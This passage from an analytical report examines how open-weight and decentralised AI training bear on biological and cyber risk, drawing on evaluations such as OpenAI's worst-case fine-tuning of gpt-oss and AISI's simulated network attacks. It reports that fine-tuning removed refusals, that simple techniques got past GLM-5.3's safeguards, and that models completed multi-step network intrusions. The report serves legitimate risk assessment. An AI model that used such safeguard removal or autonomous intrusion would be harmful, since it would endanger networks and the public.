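with length in tokens, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens cost 0.3 points.

Sending out the parameters took 14 minutes on average. In the main experiment, enough verified answers then took about 29 minutes to arrive, while a round of training took about 21. To avoid idle time, the cluster trained on answers from a version of the model two rounds old. A test on a much smaller model had found no harm from delays of up to four rounds. The scattered machines did about four times as much computation as the central cluster, partly because the project kept requesting answers until it had enough problems on which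 some answers succeeded and others failed.

More than 800 machines took part in Prime Intellect's training run, according to Epoch AI, but they were decentralised only for generating answers. The company's training cluster, validators and servers were each a single point of control, so it could have stopped the run at any time.

The improvement was small. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the model's score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a programming benchmark. Its score on AIME 2025 rose by only 0.1 points, and its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. The model also did not learn to keep to a requested length. They attribute these results to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already been through, which left less to gain and seemed to make further training less stable.

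An outside test may have been even less favourable. Kryś and colleagues say that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than QwQ-32B, citing *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). That paper came out a month before INTELLECT-2, and its main comparison covers models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the result presumably comes from the paper's online leaderboard. Kryś and colleagues don't know whether to blame the decentralised procedure or flaws that affect reinforcement learning more generally.

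A small difference in either direction means little. AIME has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, more than INTELLECT-2's whole gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that repeating the same test with different random choices changed scores by 5 to 15 points, and that switching hardware could change them by as much as 8. INTELLECT-2 is therefore very weak evidence that such a run can improve a strong model, though it is good evidence that strangers' machines can do most of the computation for reinforcement learning.

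Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the successor to INTELLECT-2, centrally. Epoch AI thinks the success of that larger run makes larger decentralised runs more feasible, because it used the same asynchronous approach. The decision to train centrally could equally mean that the company with the most experience of scattered hardware preferred a single site when it wanted the best result. In December 2025, INTELLECT-2 was still the largest decentralised run of this kind. The Teutonic-I relay of 2026 did not pool machines in this way.

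### What small budgets have bought

Different kinds of post-training improve different tasks, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them to a common unit. The "compute-equivalent gain" of an improvement is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit. If f(C) is the performance of an ordinary model trained with compute C, and f*(C) is its performance with the improvement, the gain m satisfies

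f(mC) = f*(C)

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" reviews published results for five kinds of improvement: letting a model use tools, better prompts, software that organises its work into steps, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a 20-fold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

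DeepSeek-R1 allows a rough calculation of the same kind. By Epoch AI's estimates, its base model DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 133.1 on the index, while the May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ in total and scores 142.2. Post-training therefore added about a fifth to the compute and 9.1 points to the score. To see what those points would have cost in pre-training, one can compare two models that Meta trained with the same recipe. Llama 2-70B took 5.1 times as much compute as Llama 2-13B and scores 7.9 points higher, which gives

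m = 5.1^(9.1/7.9) ≈ 6.5

The same calculation with two of Alibaba's early Qwen models gives about 4. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so these figures are rough, but they agree well with the 2023 review. Part of R1's improvement comes from writing longer answers, which takes extra compute every time someone uses the model.

A fifth of DeepSeek's compute is still about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than was used to train Covenant-72B. The Covenant network would have needed about 100 days to supply it, even if it had handled reinforcement learning as efficiently as pre-training. R1 took little compute compared with training a new base model, but far more than an individual could afford.

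The s1 project (2025) shows what a really small budget can do. Its developers fine-tuned open models on only 1,000 worked solutions, and for the later version, s1.1, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions. If each solution had 10,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 7-billion-parameter model would take

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

or about a millionth of Covenant's total. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the 7-billion-parameter version, it scored 21.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for the model it started from. That is about six questions out of 30 instead of two. OpenThinker2, a similar project, reached 41.0% from the same starting point, though it did much less well on tests that its developers had not reported.

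A fivefold gain would matter a great deal if a small group could add it to today's best open model. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold. A fivefold gain is then worth

ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.6 years

or about 7 months, enough to cancel the whole delay between open and closed models. But the companies that publish models now do extensive post-training themselves, so a downloader starts with most of the known gains already included. INTELLECT-2 ran into exactly this problem. In 2026 a small budget probably adds most in narrow areas that the original developer neglected or deliberately suppressed, which may include dangerous ones.

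### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the methods of the time did not. The reasoning in the trained models' answers already appeared in some of the base model's answers. Reinforcement learning made good answers more frequent but often narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all. Training on a stronger model's answers, however, did extend what a model could do.

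To distinguish the two effects, researchers give a model several attempts at each problem. If it has probability p of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100 attempts. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, a trained model's advantage over its starting point should shrink as the number of attempts rises. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this advantage on AIME 2024 for three models trained with reinforcement learning and for s1.1. The table gives each model's gain in percentage points.

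| Model | Method | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| II-Thought | Reinforcement learning | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | +1.5 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| s1.1-7B | Solutions from DeepSeek-R1 | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |

As the sceptics would predict, DeepScaleR's advantage almost disappears with ten attempts, while s1.1's more than doubles. But the evidence is mixed. On AIME 2025, DeepScaleR keeps a 2.2-point advantage with ten attempts, and Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret their results as showing no consistent loss of variety in the models' answers. The models are also small, and s1.1 began from a different model than the other three.

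The training method gives another reason to expect this limit. INTELLECT-2 learned by comparing 16 answers to the same problem, so it learned nothing from a problem when all 16 were wrong. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of getting at least one of 16 right, so it will almost never learn from that problem. A curriculum can get around this by having the model practise on easier problems until it can sometimes solve harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Both papers could be right, since the 2025 paper criticised existing methods and did not claim that reinforcement learning could never add an ability.

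If the sceptics are right, a small actor can only bring out abilities that an open model already has. A developer could then estimate the worst case before release by having the model attempt each dangerous task many times. But if training can add abilities, that test would not give an upper limit, and what a small actor could achieve would depend much more on how much reinforcement learning it could run. Networks like INTELLECT-2's would then matter more.

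Making a model more reliable can be dangerous even if it gains no new abilities. On a task with many steps, a few percentage points of accuracy per step can determine whether the model finishes, so making an existing ability more reliable may have much the same effect as adding a new one.

### Extra computation at run time

A small actor can also leave the model unchanged and run it more times on each problem. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 10,000-token answer. The compute used to train Covenant-72B would be enough for 100 attempts at each of 7.5 million problems. The attempts don't need to communicate, so this suits scattered hardware even better than reinforcement learning does.

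The hard part is recognising the successful attempt. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but testing a laboratory procedure may take days and use up materials each time. Without a reliable test, the user must use a weaker method, such as taking the most common answer, which fails if the model usually gets the problem wrong. The model also tends to repeat its mistakes, so more attempts may not help.

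Letting a model reason for longer also has limits. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that cutting answers short lowered scores, but that longer answers were wrong more often, especially above 10,000 tokens. Difficult problems also take longer, so this does not prove that long reasoning causes mistakes. It does suggest that a small model cannot match a large one just by writing more.

Extra run-time computation is therefore a good substitute for training when a task is easy to check and the model already succeeds occasionally. But the extra computation has to be repeated for every task, whereas a better-trained model keeps its advantage without it. This may be trivial for an attacker who needs one success, but it might not be for a company that serves millions of users.

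### Learning from a stronger model

The largest gains in the retests came from training a model to copy a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, on answers written by R1, which raised its score on AIME 2025 from 8.7% to 39.0%. Three other projects applied reinforcement learning to the same model, and their versions scored between 7.8% and 10.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues exaggerated the difference by allowing these three versions much shorter answers than DeepSeek's, but the gap is large enough that copying was probably the better method.

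A small actor can train a model on a stronger model's answers and so avoid the most compute-intensive part of reinforcement learning, which is finding good answers among many bad ones. The stronger model's answers include solutions to problems that the weaker model would never have solved. Distributed machines can help generate these answers. Before INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect organised SYNTHETIC-1, a collaborative project that used DeepSeek-R1 to produce two million reasoning samples.

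As with any distillation, the student model depends on a teacher model that someone else must build. If closed companies prevented outsiders from collecting their models' answers, small developers could still distill the best open models, but the resulting models would only approach the level of those teachers. Developers could improve them further by finding better data or doing their own reinforcement learning, both of which cost more.

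This dependence affects the two kinds of danger differently. A group that learns from others' models will normally stay behind the leaders, so defenders with access to the newest models will see most new abilities first. But their warning may last only months, because copying an ability takes far less time and compute than developing it. If models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, the group's lag offers no lasting protection. Once a teacher model above that level is freely available, anyone can use it directly, and further training only makes the same ability easier to run on smaller machines.

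## Fine-tuning experiments and specialised biological models

A developer can estimate how dangerous further training would make a model by doing that training itself before publishing the model's parameters. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open models.

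### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The test simulated an attacker who understands training well, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker has far more money than most people who download open models but far less than a leading AI company.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, in creating known biological threats. This level is fixed, but no test score defines it. Most of the tests in the study are harmless stand-ins for steps an attacker would find difficult.

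A little extra training brought the model's refusal rate close to zero and left its general ability intact. The released model had scored zero on open-ended questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

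OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so o3 was the most important comparison. On the four internal tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than a non-refusing version of o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models were about equal on average, and gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web search. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either biology or hacking.

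Before fine-tuning, at least one other open model did as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the best, but Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much more gpt-oss could help attackers than the models they could already download.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of web search. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has. Having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer did not help.

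Fine-tuning improved hacking ability much less. The original model had not refused any of these tasks, and web search rarely helped with them. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the fine-tuned version did slightly better than the original, though within the margin of error, and still did worse than o3. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks, which require many steps in a row. They mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

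### Limits of testing one's own release

OpenAI was in some ways the best organisation to run this test. It fine-tuned the model with the same tools it uses to train its own reasoning models, so its failure to reach High is more informative than an outsider's would be. But it also had an interest in releasing the model, and it chose most of the tests, the standard, and the people who decided whether the model met it. It kept the fine-tuned versions private, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking how hard it tried. SecureBio's part in the biology tests only partly solves these problems.

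The study lists several reasons why it may have underestimated the model. The training dataset was small and did not cover all the relevant skills, the model had only basic tools, and nobody tried to add hazardous knowledge through further pre-training. The release is also permanent, so anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can apply fine-tuning methods developed after the test, such as those of 2027.

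OpenAI also had a more worrying model than o3. In July 2025, shortly before releasing gpt-oss, the company began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A model about as good as o3 may therefore have been fairly close to the level at which OpenAI took extra precautions.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of comparing each new model with existing ones. If every open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases can pass the High level without any one of them appearing to increase the danger much.

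Open models have since overtaken o3 in general ability, and by April 2026 Kimi K2.6 was 4 points ahead of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This does not prove that Kimi is better at biology, but closed models have advanced a long way in that field. In April 2026 SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological-content filters switched off, and the models scored above every expert baseline on its tests of biological knowledge. If open models are four to seven months behind in biology, as they are elsewhere, they should reach similar scores between about August and November 2026.

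Only a trial with novices can measure whether a model can make them competent in a laboratory, so high scores on written questions are not enough to show it. Still, there is little reason to be reassured about the best open models of 2026 by the 2025 verdict on gpt-oss. The OpenAI researchers expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

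### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of pre-training

A developer can also try to ensure that there is no dangerous knowledge for fine-tuning to bring out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some learned from unfiltered text, and others from text without the documents that an automatic filter had flagged as related to hazardous biology. Each run took

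6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

or about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's total. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents, including many harmless ones, but the filtered models did no worse on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

To measure what the models knew about hazardous biology, the researchers asked them about related but harmless facts. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, where the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

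The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Existing safeguards of that kind usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text undid circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these safeguards, but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

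These attacks were small in absolute terms, using about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pre-training and taking less than a day on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands more at little extra cost, but they suspect that good data will be harder to get than compute. Making the harmless test material and questions cost over $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise. If they are right, access to a large distributed network would not help such an attacker much.

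Filtering training data keeps a model from learning certain knowledge, but the model can still use that knowledge if it is supplied later. When the researchers included a passage with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. A filtered model with web search can therefore look up some of what it never learned, if the information is public. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search without the model. This is only partly convincing, because a novice may find a technical paper and not understand it.

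Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, stopped models from using the supplied passage. But no defence in the study, alone or in combination, withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage at once.

How thoroughly a developer filters probably matters a great deal. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Half of a large collection may be enough to learn from. The *Deep Ignorance* models are also much weaker than the leading open models, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related ones.

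Above all, this protection exists only if the organisation that pre-trains a model chooses to filter its data. Someone who finds a filtered model unhelpful can download an unfiltered one. Participants in a decentralised run can choose their own data, and such runs have already produced models much larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering is therefore most useful while a few companies supply nearly all the capable open models, and it becomes less useful as pre-training gets cheaper.

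### How little compute a specialised model needs

A model trained only on DNA or proteins can use all its compute for biology. The best-known examples are ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, and Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report training a version with 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter. The usual formula gives

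6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This figure is approximate because Evo 2 is not a standard Transformer. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* gives a total of just over 10²⁴ FLOP for the ESM3 model. The two figures are consistent with Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, which says Evo 2 took about twice as many FLOP as ESM3. The table also includes a smaller version of Evo 2 and its predecessor Evo 1, which Arc Institute's *Evo* says was trained on over 300 billion DNA letters.

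| Model | Learned from | Parameters | Training FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 7 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 1/40 |
| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA | 7 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1/5 |
| Covenant-72B | Mostly web text | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 98 billion | over 10²⁴ | over 2 times |
| Evo 2, larger version | DNA | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | nearly 5 times |

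The largest biological models are therefore beyond what any decentralised run has achieved. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that training Evo 2 took several months on more than 2,000 H100 chips. But this gap is much smaller than the 1,000-fold gap between decentralised runs and the leading language models. If the largest decentralised runs keep growing fivefold a year, one will match Evo 2 in early 2027. At full speed, the Covenant network could already have done the computation for training Evo 1 in about two days, if it handled such a model as efficiently as its own.

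A run as small as Evo 1's hardly needs distributed training, since one modest cluster is enough. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* concludes that the availability and quality of data probably limit progress in biological models more than compute does, and that this may be even more true of capabilities that people could misuse. The largest biological runs are still about a hundred times smaller than the largest runs across the AI industry.

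Even within biology, models that use less compute can be better at specific tasks. According to Epoch AI, the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as top specialised models like AlphaFold, which predict one property of a protein. Yet NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) finds that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes a large protein model from 2023 that took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, six times the level at which a US executive order required developers of such models to report.

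### Bacteriophages designed with Evo

In September 2025, King and colleagues reported using Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. *Science* published the study in August 2026. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, the models generated thousands of candidates, the researchers tested about 300, and 16 worked. The review *Phage Therapy in Plant Disease Management* describes the 16 as substantially new in evolutionary terms. They still shared more than 90% of their sequence with known bacteriophages, and Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* notes that they are dangerous only to the bacterium *E. coli*.

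This is good evidence that a model far from the compute frontier can do difficult design work, since even the larger version of Evo 2 took about 220 times less compute than Grok 4. It is much weaker evidence about designing viruses that infect people, because only about 5% of the tested designs worked, and researchers can test hundreds of bacteriophages on bacteria far more quickly and safely than they could test human viruses. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain expects efficiency to improve but doubts there will be a qualitative leap, because genetic data is limited and will remain so.

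Evo 2's developers also excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. In their own tests, the model predicted the genomes of such viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses were unrelated to laboratory measurements. Epoch AI warns that users can undo such exclusions by fine-tuning once a model's parameters are public, though this general warning is not based on a test of Evo 2.

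It is also unclear how broad an exclusion has to be. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Scientific American that nobody knows whether a model would need data on a particular virus to recreate it or could extrapolate from a more general collection. Extrapolation would be much harder to guard against.

### How open the tools are

Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 biological models released since September 2024, including the leading language models. Only 3.2% had documented safeguards, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. Among the leading language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. About 23% of all models had open weights, 58% came with public code for running them, and 3.8% were available only through a controlled interface.

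These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because many of the models help design drugs or ordinary proteins and may need no safeguards. A language model also extracted most of the data without a person checking every entry. An earlier assessment of 57 leading biological tools, which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises, is more informative about danger. It placed 13 of them in its highest category of concern and another 15 in a category that called for individual follow-up. Some of the 13 can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. RAND plans a continuously updated index because most existing assessments are static.

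Developers of biological tools also build on one another's work, as language-model developers do. About a fifth of the models in Epoch's survey are fine-tuned versions of existing models, and 58 of them start from one family of open protein models, ESM-2. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that Biohub, a non-profit that recruited the EvolutionaryScale team, has published a newer generation of these models. A small group can therefore often avoid even the modest cost of training a model from scratch.

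NTI's assessment describes progress before spring 2026 as refinement, with no fundamental shifts. Large biological models still struggle with cases unlike their training data and with predicting the effects of mutations in viruses.

### Whether design is the hard part

The main objection to worrying about these tools is that design is only a small part of causing harm, because an attacker still needs the materials and laboratory skill to make and test the design. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop some attackers at the manufacturing stage, but much of this screening is voluntary. Scientific American reports that Microsoft found AI-generated toxic protein sequences that passed screening, and that the researchers then rushed out software patches.

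Some state programmes and well-equipped laboratories already have the skill and materials to make a biological weapon, and may lack only the design. A narrow model could supply it with far less compute than a frontier model uses. But there are few such groups, and they could already do great harm with existing pathogens, so a design tool would help them only if they wanted an agent with properties not found in nature. A state could probably train such a model itself, so restricting open models would not stop it.

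For less skilled attackers, the argument depends on general language models. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that these models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. If so, lack of skill is a weaker barrier than the objection assumes. Their evidence is examples of what models can explain, and a good explanation may not be enough for someone with no laboratory experience.

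A language model could also make specialised tools easier to use. In a July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says AI agents can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. It also warns that agents may help users recreate capabilities that a tool's developer removed. An attacker might then combine an open language model with an open biological model, neither of which would have to be the best of its kind.

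Limits on compute would do little to prevent this combination, since both parts may already be available to download. Doni Bloomfield, a biosecurity researcher at Fordham University, and his colleagues instead propose restricting the most hazardous training data, such as data that would teach a model to make viruses more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Scientific American compares the idea to the rules that confine the most dangerous pathogens to high-security laboratories. A limit on data would apply to models of any size, but it would not help with data that is already public.

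## Cyber tests, incidents and human trials

Limits on data or compute help only if they keep models below the danger level, so it is important to know roughly where that level is. In computer security, evaluators can look for it fairly directly by having a model attack a simulated network. If the model succeeds, the danger level for networks of that kind is no higher than that model's ability. A failure shows much less, because the same model might succeed with better tools, more attempts or an expert's guidance.

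### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking full control of it requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

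In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second, with 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

An open-weight model completed the attack about three months later. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the attack once in 10 attempts, apparently the first open-weight model to do so. Moonshot later published the parameters under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's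 *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

| Model | Open-weight | Date | Attempts completed | Average step reached, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | No | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | June 2026 | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US models | No | By July 2026 | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

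One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%, so the completion counts alone cannot distinguish Kimi K3 from Mythos Preview. The average step reached is a better guide, and Kimi K3's was still five steps below Mythos Preview's average from April.

Occasional success may be enough for an attacker, though. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost about $46. If Kimi K3 costs about the same to run and succeeds a tenth of the time, an attacker would spend about $460 per success. Failed attempts on a real network might alert the victim, but an attacker with no particular target can try ten companies once each.

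UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulation doesn't support a broader conclusion because it has no active defenders or defensive software, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a route its designers deliberately included. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

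Someone who downloads such a model needs no training run. Running a model with 40 billion active parameters for 100 million tokens takes about

2 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

or 1/60,000 of the compute used to train Covenant-72B. A decentralised project that pre-trains its own model is in a much worse position. Covenant-72B performs like a model from 2023, and no model of any kind had finished the attack before April 2026.

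### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

AISI also measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on a broader set of tests. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

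AISI estimates from these results that the delay is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It gives less weight to the network simulations because it has only a few of them and because a model that stalls halfway may be bad at long tasks in general rather than at hacking. AISI also didn't try especially hard to get the most out of the open models, and an attacker who did might find the gap slightly smaller.

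Epoch AI's estimate is at the upper end of that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, scores as well as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag is somewhat longer than the roughly four months Epoch found for general ability, which suggests that open models are not unusually strong at hacking.

A model that trails the leaders by months can be much less capable, because the leaders improve in jumps. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The leading models achieved this with 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 with none. Open models were still well short of Mythos on this test in June, when Uren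 (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that there was little point in restricting access to it.

They may have caught up by the end of the summer. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August and reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, according to a social-media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Z.ai has an interest in reporting a high score, but its figure for GLM-5.2 agrees with the 24% that CAISI measured, which makes the GLM-5.3 figure more believable.

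Z.ai says it got this improvement from post-training alone, using more tasks, training environments and computing power on the same base model as GLM-5.2. If so, the jump in hacking ability took about two months and no new pre-training. Anyone could have started from GLM-5.2's published parameters. This is stronger evidence for the post-training route than INTELLECT-2's small gains, but it doesn't show that a small group could have done the same, because Z.ai is a large company and the reported figures don't include how much computing power it used.

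Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the model can build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open ones as dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues also quote CAISI, which sells no products, as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

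Some evidence suggests that defenders have used the delay. The post reproduced by Mediafax also summarises a paper on 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview. These firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40% more than 26 large firms from elsewhere. Anthropic chose the 13, so even the smaller difference may partly reflect the kind of firms they were. The paper also did not measure how many flaws were repaired.

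### A harder network

Closed models have since completed much harder attacks than the 32-step one. AISI spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

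The result does not show that AI can break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was watching the network, that one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

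The Centre expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so with a delay of 4 to 7 months, a comparable open model would appear between January and April. This projection assumes that companies keep publishing their best models, and that open models can catch up with a sudden jump as quickly as with gradual progress. AISI warned in July that its measurements could not show whether the second assumption holds.

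The 32-step attack is now the more relevant test for an organisation that does not improve its defences. Its network is roughly as easy to attack as it was in April, but the number of models able to attack it has grown from one, which Anthropic restricted, to a handful, including at least one that anyone can download.

### Finding flaws with and without help

If small, cheap models can find the same software flaws as the leading models, restricting the leading models protects very little. Whether they can depends on how much of the work the tester does for them. Recognising a mistake in ten lines of code is useful, but an attacker facing an unfamiliar program does not know which ten lines to show the model.

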